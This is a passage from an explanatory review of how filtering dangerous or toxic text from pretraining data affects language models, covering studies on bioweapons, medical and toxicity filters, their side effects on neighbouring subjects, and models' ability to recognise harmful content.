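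The "No-Bio" control includes four medical subjects, so if the filter damaged medical knowledge, the control's score would fall too, and the gap between biology and "No-Bio" would understate the damage near the target. The fall would also be easy to miss, because the medical subjects make up about 6% of the control's questions, and a 10-point fall in all four would lower its score by 0.6 points. It would be better to leave medicine out of the control and score it separately.

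### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Chen and colleagues targeted a wider range of content, covering four types of weapon, and compared several ways to detect it. They chose a classifier built from a small language model, then trained matched pairs of models at a range of removal thresholds.

They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio. For harmless abilities, they used all of MMLU, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions on their own (which they call natural science), mathematics, and the model's perplexity on prose and code. They report each result relative to the unfiltered model. For multiple-choice tests, they divide the filtered model's score above chance by the unfiltered model's score above chance.

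At the threshold chosen in the post, accuracy on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%. The filtered model scored 5.8 points above chance and the unfiltered model 8.7, a relative score of 0.67. This is why the post describes a 33% reduction although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. In O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice results, the relative score on WMDP-Bio is 0.58 for the strong filter and 0.50 for the weak one. On MMLU, the relative scores are 0.91 and 0.99. The strong filter's 1.7-point fall on MMLU is therefore about 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance.

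For prose and code, the relative score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's. If perplexity rises by 5%, the score is 0.95. This puts every result on a scale where 1 means no change, but the units differ, so a score of 0.95 on prose doesn't represent the same loss of ability as 0.95 on MMLU.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any test of harmless abilities at the selected threshold. Across the other thresholds, filtering didn't seem to hurt four of the five abilities. Scores for the fifth, mathematics, rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks like noise. Each threshold needed its own trained model, so these results are better evidence than a single matched pair of models would be. A large and consistent loss in chemistry or biology should have appeared in several of the models.

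A moderate loss could still have escaped notice. The models were weak, and even the unfiltered one scored less than nine points above chance on harmful knowledge. The post doesn't give its natural science accuracy, but suppose it was 35%, or 10 points above chance. MMLU's high school and college papers in biology and chemistry have 757 questions, enough to detect a fall of about 5 points with an unpaired comparison or about 3 with a paired one. Filtering could therefore remove a third of the model's above-chance score in natural science, the same proportion as it removed for harmful knowledge, and even a paired comparison would only just detect the loss. Pooling results from several filter thresholds would reduce this uncertainty, but the post doesn't report doing this.

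The researchers found that an overly aggressive filter harmed neighboring science first, with the "main compromise" on chemistry and biology. We would expect this if the filter's mistakes cluster near its target, and it is consistent with their decision to score these subjects separately. The absence of a significant drop therefore depends on the threshold. A developer who wanted a larger reduction in harmful knowledge would have to accept more risk to ordinary science.

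The way the researchers chose the filter may make the result look slightly better than it is. To compare detection methods, they had a language model write harmless documents by answering MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and harmful documents by answering WMDP's. They then picked the final filter based on how much harmful knowledge it removed from the trained models and how much natural science knowledge it preserved. The natural science questions therefore helped select the filter and were also the main test of its side effects on subjects close to the filtered one. A filter selected this way may do less damage to topics that MMLU covers than to topics it doesn't cover, such as immunology.

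### What replaced the removed text

If a developer removes documents without replacing them, the filtered model trains on less text, and a lower score might reflect only the reduced training. Both studies avoided this problem by keeping the amount of training equal, so their comparisons measure the combined effect of removing some text and adding other text.

Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool, so new documents replaced the removed ones. In the first phase, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text, which repeated some documents. Neither method restores much of the near domain. In the hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents used earlier, the looser filter removed 50 documents and cut the near domain from 100 to 70. Replacing those 50 with a random draw from similar filtered text would bring the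 near domain back to only about 74.

The developer could instead fill the gap with harmless documents from the near domain, which would bring that domain to 120. The model would then train on more legitimate immunology and infectious-disease medicine than it would have without a filter. Its average score for the subject could be good even if it had lost particular facts, because the added documents would cover different facts.

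O'Brien and colleagues did something like this in the weak filter's final phase, when they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents in this phase and the classifier removed 4.96%, so about 4.4% of the unfiltered data was flagged but cleared. If the replacement was roughly one for one, the weak-filter model was trained on more than twice as many of these documents as the unfiltered model. The strong-filter model was trained on none of them.

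The weak filter's nearly unchanged MMLU score is evidence that filtering has little effect on general test scores when developers also deliberately supply related harmless text, but it doesn't show that removal alone was harmless. The strong filter is closer to a test of removal alone, and its model scored lower on MMLU. This gives developers a reason to replace what they remove with related text, although chance variation in training may account for part of the 1.6-point gap between the two models.

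A developer with plenty of unused text can easily replace what it filters out, but one that already trains on nearly all the good scientific text it can find would have to repeat documents or have a model write new ones. The two studies don't test how well those substitutes work for specialized subjects.

### The case that the cost is small

O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that filtering does little harm to a model's abilities. They used a crude blocklist and chose to remove too much rather than too little. The filter removed nearly a tenth of all documents, many of them harmless, but most benchmark scores hardly changed. In the blog post, they say that this surprised them and made them think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. They expect better filters to remove far less text for the same effect.

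Results from the model with the higher classifier threshold support this expectation. The filter removed only about 1% of documents in the first phase and 2% in the last, yet the model's cloze score on WMDP-Bio fell from 36.3% to 29.4%, more than half of the distance to chance. A more precise filter like this would leave most of the near domain in place but would also leave more dangerous knowledge in the model.

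Filtering also compares well with at least one alternative, circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model so that its internal processing is disrupted when the target subject comes up. In EleutherAI's results, circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's MMLU score by 1.3 points and its HellaSwag score by 5.3, while neither of the two main filters lowered HellaSwag at all. A variant that adds adversarial training lowered HellaSwag less but lowered MMLU by 2.2 points. A developer who has to choose some safeguard should compare filtering with these methods as well as with doing nothing.

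The filtered models could still read and use biology they had not learned when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the target domain. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. This is a drawback for security, since an attacker could supply the missing papers. It also suggests that a search tool could make up for some of the lost facts for legitimate users, at least when the user or the model knows what to look for.

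O'Brien and colleagues warn in their 2025 preprint that removing so much data "may impact model behavior in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". They add that they consider better filters a solvable engineering problem. They dropped the warning from the limitations section of the conference version, but they note there that the study covers one model size, one target domain and only multiple-choice tests of that domain. The models also weren't trained to follow instructions, so the study can't show how filtering affects advice to a nurse or a vaccine researcher.

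Anthropic has since described filtering as "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with fixed capabilities. This objection would hold even if the filter had no side effects on neighboring subjects. Some biologists legitimately need the removed knowledge itself, and a single filtered model can't provide it to them while withholding it from everyone else.

### Released models without an unfiltered counterpart

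Several companies have mentioned filtering for deployed models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI hinted at some filtering for the proprietary GPT-4o and for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues also cite reports from Google on Gemma 3, from Meta and from Anthropic. They say none of these developers gives precise details of what it removed, how it removed it, how much text was involved or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman told Fortune that companies avoid discussing their training data partly for competitive reasons and partly because they worry about copyright.

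Even with full details of the filter, benchmark scores for a released model would not reveal collateral loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested several open-weight models on the whole of WMDP-Bio, and the results illustrate the problem:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions |
|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, 6.9 billion parameters | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 61.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 67.3% |
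| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 72.4% |

Gemma 3, whose developer Google reports filtering harmful content, scored 8 points above a model trained with no safety filter and 6 points below OLMo 2. Neither gap shows how much the filter affected Gemma 3's knowledge of biology, because the models also differ in size, in the amount and quality of their training text, and in many other ways. It also isn't clear that Google's filter was aimed at biological weapons.

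The same difficulty applies to the near domain. If a filtered model scores 60% on immunology, an otherwise identical unfiltered model might have scored 60% or 75%. Comparing immunology with another subject in the same model doesn't solve this, because models are better at some subjects than others even without filtering. The comparison would only work if we knew how large the gap between the two subjects would have been without the filter.

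Post-training also makes it harder to tell what a filter changed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of selected text. Its abstract summarizes the model's safety by reporting that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates describe behavior after post-training, not what the model learned in pretraining. If a chat model fails to answer a harmless question about vaccines, it may lack the knowledge because of a filter, may never have learned it for other reasons, or may know the answer and refuse to give it.

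When a developer releases the base model (the version before post-training), outsiders can to some extent separate refusals from missing knowledge, but they still can't tell whether the filter caused a gap in knowledge. Training an unfiltered version of a model as large as Beam would be very expensive. A developer could instead train two much smaller models that differ only in whether the same filter was applied to their training data, and publish their scores by subject. The results might not carry over exactly to the large model, but they would at least measure the filter's effect.

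## Prediction loss on text and answers from neighbouring subjects

The models in most public matched pairs are too weak to answer many specialized questions correctly, with or without a filter, so several groups have compared models by loss instead. These comparisons show side effects on neighbouring subjects more clearly than benchmark accuracy does, but their implications for users are harder to determine.

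This approach predates filters for dangerous knowledge. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied filters for toxic language, meaning rude or disrespectful text that might make someone leave a discussion. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters at DeepMind on web text, after removing every document that an automatic classifier scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. It raised the loss by 0.9 on the documents most likely to be toxic, as intended, but also by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic.

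Filtering raised the loss more on some harmless text than on the rest. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans. Toxicity classifiers are known to flag harmless text that mentions minority groups or uses their dialects, so a filter built on one removes too much of this text.

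These effects would hardly change the average loss on web text. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in their corpus. At that share, even a rise of 1.0 in the loss on those documents would add less than 0.001 to the average.

### Why loss registers changes near chance level

Task loss can also change when both models answer wrongly, as weak models often do. Suppose an evaluator asks a biology question in cloze format. The unfiltered model gives the tokens of the correct answer an average probability of 10% and those of a wrong answer 12%, so it picks the wrong answer. The filtered model gives the correct answer 6.4% and the wrong one 12%, so it makes the same mistake. Accuracy is unchanged, but task loss rises from 2.30 to 2.75.

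A weak model's answers often depend on factors that have little to do with the subject, such as word frequency or answer length, so a filter can remove much of what the model had begun to learn without changing many of its answers. Task loss changes a little on every question, so a test with 454 questions yields 454 measured differences rather than a few dozen changed answers. Loss on ordinary text provides a measurement for every token.

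### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the target domain and biology as the near domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the selection of educational web pages mentioned earlier, because ordinary web text contained too little medicine. Even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary web text.

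Their definition of medicine covers diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not public health, epidemiology, or non-medical genetics and biochemistry. Immunology would be in the near domain of a bioweapons filter, but here it is part of the target, so the results can't show directly how such a filter affects it. Biology relates to medicine in a similar way to how immunology relates to dangerous virology, since each pair shares many facts and has a blurred boundary.

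The study compares document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in them were medical, so the filter discarded roughly as much non-medical text as medical text. It also missed some medical text, because 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

With token masking, the model still uses the flagged words as context for the words that follow, but training doesn't adjust it to predict them. In "the nurse inserted the catheter and went home", the flagged words would be "inserted the catheter". Token removal replaces the flagged words with a blank marker, so the model can't pick up medical knowledge from the context, but it has to learn from sentences with missing words.

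To compare token filtering and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They plotted each model's loss on medical papers against its loss on biology preprints. A good filter would greatly raise medical loss without changing biology loss. At any given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

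Plotting the whole curve matters because any filter looks harmless if it removes little. If one filter raises biology loss by less than another at a single threshold, it might be more selective, or it might raise medicine loss by less too. In a related experiment with token masking, Rathi and Radford found that stricter thresholds worsened performance in all areas tested.

After sorting the test papers by subject, they also removed individual tokens that didn't belong to each paper's subject, so medical terms in a biology preprint shouldn't count toward the biology loss. A rise in that loss is therefore more likely to mean that the model has become worse at predicting biology itself. But because biology papers often discuss disease, the test may understate how much worse the model predicts whole papers.

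### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss of 0.2 is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford convert loss into training compute. They plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against the compute used to train them, and find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's actual compute divided by that amount, so a filtered model that used 30 times as much has a slowdown of 30.

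For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was around 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown was less in smaller models.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to come from extrapolating below that range and is best read as an order of magnitude.

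Slowdowns also grow much faster than the increases in loss they are calculated from, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration. A loss 2% above the unfiltered model's then corresponds to a slowdown of 1.5, a loss 10% above it to a slowdown of 6.7, and a loss 56% above it to a slowdown of about 7,000. A rise in biology loss that looks negligible on a graph could therefore be equivalent to wasting a third of the training compute.

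The biology slowdown is therefore as important as the medical one. Rathi and Radford plot it in the panel next to medicine but don't give an exact figure to compare with 7,000 and 30.

### Biology questions at 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford gave multiple-choice tests only to their largest models, after teaching them the format with 122,000 general multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. In the main text, Rathi and Radford report "no noticeable degradation" on the subjects they meant to preserve, which included MMLU's biology questions. But in the caption of the chart showing the same results, they write that token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology and had no effect on more distant subjects.

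Both descriptions can be fair. As calculated earlier, even a paired comparison on MMLU's 454 high school and college biology questions would usually miss a drop of less than about 4 points. A drop of a point or two would be visible in a bar chart without being statistically significant. It is still worth reporting, because a side effect would be most likely in biology. Someone who read only the main text would not know that scores had fallen slightly in biology, the one wanted subject that borders on medicine.

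### Task loss on biology questions

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the clearest numbers. The paper, from EPFL, proposes a method for suppressing knowledge during pretraining and uses models trained with ordinary document filtering as a baseline. Each of these filtered models has a matched unfiltered counterpart, at four model sizes. As in Rathi and Radford's study, medicine is the target and biology is the near domain.

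The filter ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. The researchers computed task loss, averaged over the tokens of each correct answer. The medical questions came from four benchmarks, the biology questions from MMLU's high school and college biology subjects, and the general questions from 46 other MMLU subjects. The table gives the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's, so a positive number means the filtered model predicts worse. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

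| Parameters | General text, loss | General questions, task loss | Biology questions, task loss | Medical questions, task loss | Biology rise ÷ medical rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.24 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.29 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |

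At every size, the filtered model predicted general text slightly better than the unfiltered one but biology answers considerably worse. The filter increased loss in biology by between a quarter and a third as much as in medicine. In the largest model, the typical probability of a token in a correct biology answer fell by about 36%, compared with 72% in medicine and 3% in the general subjects.

General loss fell because both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered one saw more general text in place of medical text. The test documents also favored the filtered model, because Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on documents that would have passed the filter, which excluded the biology that the filter wrongly removes. They acknowledge that filtering and testing may share blind spots because both use the same classifier.

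Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting, so the biology result could be noise. However, they averaged task loss over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training. At the final checkpoint alone, which the paper reports for the three smaller sizes, biology loss rose by 0.43, 0.30 and 0.42, close to the averages. Task loss on the general questions rose or fell by at most 0.10, which gives a rough idea of the random variation, though the biology test has far fewer questions and is probably noisier. Biology loss rose at all four sizes, each time by at least three times that 0.10.

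The filter's low precision probably explains much of the damage. On labeled test documents, it had 99% recall and 45% precision, so more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. O'Brien and colleagues measured almost the same figures, 98% and 44%, for their bioweapons blocklist, but the two test sets differ too much for a direct comparison.

Token filtering didn't improve the ratio. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with token removal, set to hide 15 to 20% of tokens. In the largest model, task loss rose by 1.01 in biology and 3.04 in medicine. Both increases were more than twice those from document filtering, and the increase in biology was again a third of the increase in medicine. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding, which compared the filters at equal medical loss and used running text rather than answers to questions. But it suggests that a developer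 who switches to token filtering to remove more of the target should also expect a larger loss in neighbouring subjects.

The results were less favorable on running text. In two versions of the 113-million-parameter model, trained with different optimizers, document filtering raised the loss on biology preprints 1.29 and 1.41 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers. On this measure, the filter harmed biology, the neighboring subject, more than medicine, its target, even though the biology set excluded immunology, microbiology and six other subjects close to medicine.

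One possible reason is that the preprints describe current research, while MMLU's biology questions mostly test textbook facts that appear in many places. A filter would then do more damage on the preprints. The difference might also come from the test texts, since the biology set consists of abstracts, which have a higher density of technical terms than full papers. Glarou and Jaggi give this ratio only for their smallest models, so it can't settle the question. But the ratio does show that the size of a side effect relative to the intended effect depends heavily on the test.

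### When the neighboring text stays in

In the examples so far, a filter harms the near domain by mistakenly removing documents from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports harm that such mistakes don't fully explain. The paper mainly presents a way to confine chosen knowledge to a removable part of a model, but the researchers also trained filtered models for comparison.

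The experiment used English Wikipedia and models with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles. The weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps. The losses are averages over three runs, so chance affects them less than it affects results from single matched pairs.

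Both filters lowered the loss on general topics such as culture, geography and history, as in Glarou and Jaggi's results. The strict filter raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which is unsurprising because it removed those subjects. The weak filter also raised the loss on those subjects, even though it left every article labelled with them in the training text.

Shilov and colleagues say they expected this rise in loss, since the subjects overlap. An article about an infection relies on facts about cells that a biology article explains, and a model that never read the explanation will predict the medical article less well. If this is the cause, even a filter with perfect precision would do some harm in neighbouring subjects. The labels could also account for part of the rise, because each article received only one. The weak filter would have removed an article on malaria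 that scored slightly higher for biology than for medicine. The paper shows the size of the rise only in a graph.

An average loss can also mislead if a few tokens dominate it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average rises by 0.1 if the loss on every token rises by 0.1. It also rises by 0.1 if ten tokens become extremely improbable and the loss on each rises by 10, but then the model would predict the other 99% of the text as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on each token of their biology test set. Their own method shifted the distribution toward moderately higher losses, without a long tail of extreme values.

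This check supports using average loss in such experiments, but it covers only the target domain, and Shilov and colleagues ran it mainly to defend their own method. Nobody has published the same plot for a neighboring subject after ordinary filtering. It would be easy to make and could show whether the model has become slightly worse at everything in biology or has lost certain terms completely.

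### Whether a user would notice

In medicine, prediction loss and the usefulness of answers worsened together. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium that produces the toxin. The model trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model gave a fluent answer about food poisoning but named the wrong bacteria. On another question, it described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a failure of the pancreas. A 30-fold slowdown was enough to produce confident errors that a patient might not recognize.

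Rathi and Radford didn't ask the models open questions about biology. Their other test of written answers used general instructions, and the filtered models did very slightly worse on it. The claim that higher loss goes with less useful answers is therefore well supported only for large rises in loss in the target domain, and the rises in the near domain are smaller.

A model can also get noticeably worse at predicting text without its writing seeming worse. The strictest toxicity filter left Welbl and colleagues' model with about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters still found its text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as before, with differences of 4% at most. They weren't checking facts, so their ratings are evidence only of fluency.

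Another weakness of task loss is that it doesn't account for wrong answers. In the earlier example, the filtered model gave the correct answer a probability of 6.4% instead of 10%, while the tempting wrong answer stayed at 12%. If the filter had made all biological vocabulary less probable, the wrong answer might have fallen too, from 12% to 7.7%. Task loss would rise by the same amount, but the model would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Glarou and Jaggi report only the loss on correct answers, so some of the 0.44 rise in biology may reflect unfamiliar words rather than missing facts. Subtracting the loss on the wrong answers would help to separate the two.

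Shilov and colleagues partly correct for this problem. After training, they adjust the probability of each token by a fixed amount that is the same in every context. This would remove most of the disadvantage of a model that only underestimates how often biological words occur. The filtered model's loss on biology-adjacent topics was still higher than the unfiltered model's, which makes it more likely that the weak filter removed some real knowledge.

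Conversely, a small rise in loss doesn't prove that little was lost. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict, and they dilute a large change in a few others. If a filter makes a model ten times less likely to write a particular passage of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by only ln(10)/100, or 0.023. In a 200-token abstract, a drop in the crucial term's probability from 50% to 5% would raise the average loss by only 0.012.

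Welbl and colleagues prove a related result for filters that screen a model's output instead of its training data. If such a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's samples, it cannot raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n. This holds even if the filter rejects every text that mentions a female actor. They conclude that a small gap in loss doesn't show that bias is low, though a large gap can demonstrate bias. The same caution applies when a developer reports a small change in loss on immunology papers.

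The biology results lie between these cases. Rises of 0.30 to 0.49 in task loss are too large and consistent to dismiss. A model that assigns correct answers a third less probability has very likely lost some ability, but nobody has measured how many more wrong answers a student or nurse would receive.

### From one billion parameters to larger models

Glarou and Jaggi's largest model has about a billion parameters and trained on some 20 billion tokens. Beam, the open-weight model described earlier, has almost 500 times as many parameters and trained on more than 1,000 times as much text. The four sizes in the table give little basis for extrapolating to Beam, because the rise in biology loss shows no steady trend over their ninefold range. It was highest in the smallest model, lowest in the next, and then grew again.

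Side effects are likely to be smaller in deployed models. A fact that appears once or twice in a small model's training data will appear in many documents in a training set a thousand times larger, and some of those documents will pass the filter. Larger models also learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford argue that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target but leaves some of the wanted material, from which a sufficiently large model can learn the wanted abilities. They tested this only on models with up to 521 million parameters.

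The measured losses are also larger than a developer should expect from a narrower filter, because medicine is a huge subject and removing it took out 20% of all tokens. The bioweapons filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested each removed less than a tenth of documents. A filter that leaves most of biology in place should do less harm to a model's performance on biology.

But a small model can lose only what it would otherwise have learned, and a billion-parameter model learns little about matching a vaccine to a new strain of influenza, with or without a filter. These experiments therefore mostly measure the loss of basic biology. A much larger unfiltered model would also learn specialized facts that appear in only a few papers, and extra training text does little to protect those facts if the filter catches every paper that contains them. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the medical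 slowdown grew with model size. If filtering affects the near domain in the same way as the target, larger models could lose more there too.

Loss on common biology may therefore shrink with scale while loss on specialized biology grows, and a single average over biology text could hide both changes. O'Brien and colleagues have released models nearly seven times the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest. Computing these models' loss on immunology papers or vaccine questions would start to test this without training a new model.

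## Whether filtered models still recognise harmful content

Benchmark accuracy and prediction loss mostly measure how much a model knows about a subject, but not whether it can tell that a message is hateful or that someone asking about a virus wants to spread it. Recognising harm is a separate ability, and a filter that removes harmful text also removes the examples a model could learn it from.

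Knowledge benchmarks barely test whether a model can recognise harmful content. MMLU's virology questions cover how viruses work, not whether a request about a virus is dangerous. The closest MMLU subject to this skill is moral scenarios, which tests whether a model can tell if everyday actions are wrong. A model could become much worse at spotting a disguised insult and still get the same scores on MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag.

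Online platforms need models that can recognise harmful content to moderate what people post. Developers need the same ability in guardrail models, which check the messages that go into and out of a chatbot. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits three guardrail models, each with 8 billion parameters. Each model takes a sentence and returns a label such as safe or unsafe, along with a category of harm. Developers often build such classifiers by training a general language model further, and if that model's original data contained little harmful text, the extra training has to make up for it. HateBERT, an older hate-speech detector, is a general model retrained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

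Refusal training also depends on the model recognising harmful content, because it sees only some harmful requests paired with refusals and has to extend the pattern to new ones. Reflection removed sexual content and some personal data from Beam's pretraining text, then trained the model to follow safety principles. A model trained this way may have to refuse requests for kinds of material it has rarely read.

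A developer that hosts its own model can use a separate classifier to recognise harmful content, possibly the same one that filtered the training data. It then matters less if the main model is worse at recognising that content. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, so any refusals have to come from the model itself.

### Toxicity filters of different strengths

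Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided the first controlled evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, or on the Pile, which combines 22 sources. Before training, they scored every document with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained a separate model for each threshold. They also trained one on data filtered with a blocklist of obscene words, and another on data filtered with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

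They then fine-tuned each model on four recognition tasks and tested it on new examples from the same datasets. In Social Bias Frames, the model judges whether a post is offensive. Toxigen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using slurs. The other two tasks are rounds 3 and 4 of DynaHate, which contain messages that people wrote to fool an existing classifier. The table gives the C4 results, where higher scores mean better recognition.

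| Filter | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes least toxic) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
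| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

The strictest filter lowered the Toxigen score by only 0.9 points but lowered the DynaHate scores by 6.9 and 8.6 points, so a developer who tested only on Toxigen would have seen almost no damage.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since Longpre and colleagues trained one model per filter. Their experiments with text-quality filters include a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, which differs from the first by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on DynaHate 3. A mild toxicity filter changes the scores by about as much. The strictest filter has a much larger effect, since its DynaHate scores are 5.3 and 7.9 points below the lower of the two unfiltered results.

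The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount, so the model probably did not get worse simply because the strictest filter left it nearly 40% less text to learn from. Removing code and mathematics from the Pile left 80.9% of the text and raised the combined recognition score by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that left 80.7% lowered it by 1.6%. The damage also depends on the corpus. On the Pile, the strictest filter lowered the DynaHate scores by only about 3 points.

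Longpre and colleagues also tested the C4 models on question-answering datasets. With the strictest filter, scores fell by 4.4% on questions from the web, 3.8% on Wikipedia, 2.5% on biomedical questions and 0.3% on academic ones. The average score fell by 2.7%, which the researchers say may be due to the smaller amount of text. The biomedical drop may be mostly noise, because the score was already 3.0% lower when the filter removed only 5% of the text and hardly changed as the filter became stricter.

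The filter achieved its purpose, and a combined measure of how much toxic text the model wrote fell by 52%. But the model also became worse at recognising toxic text. Its score on DynaHate 4 fell by about 10%, nearly four times as much as the question-answering average.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added abusive text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They used a fixed amount of C4 as clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. At each share, they trained two models with about a billion parameters, using different random seeds.

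In the recognition test, each model saw four solved examples and then answered yes or no to whether a Toxigen statement was toxic. The models got steadily better at this as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, but their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%, and MMLU went from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%.

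Li and colleagues also used probes to look for the concept of toxicity inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and its accuracy shows how easily a concept can be read from them. The researchers trained one for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan data, the average probe was only about 0.9 points more accurate (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

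Those heads matter for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted concept while it generates text. Li and colleagues suggest that when a concept is rare in the training text, the model represents it in nearly the same way as unrelated concepts. They saw this in a very small model trained on artificial sequences, where the overlap shrank as the rare pattern appeared more often. If the same happens with toxicity, steering a model trained on little toxic text will also disrupt other things it has learned.

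The table compares the toxicity of the models' responses to Toxigen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.

| Method used after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

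The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without any intervention, but less toxic with each of the four methods. Under weak steering, the two models had almost the same loss on ordinary text, 2.63 for the clean model and 2.65 for the 4chan model. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. The benefit of 4chan under steering was greatest when it made up 10% of the training data.

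This is good evidence that some exposure to toxic text helps a small model recognise and avoid it. It is weaker evidence that the toxicity itself was responsible, because 4chan also contains slang, arguments and jokes that are rare in C4. Adding text from an equally informal but polite forum would help separate the two explanations.

### Safety training after filtering

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied how filtering affects later safety training. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After safety training, all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, they then fine-tuned the models on mathematics word problems and tested them again.

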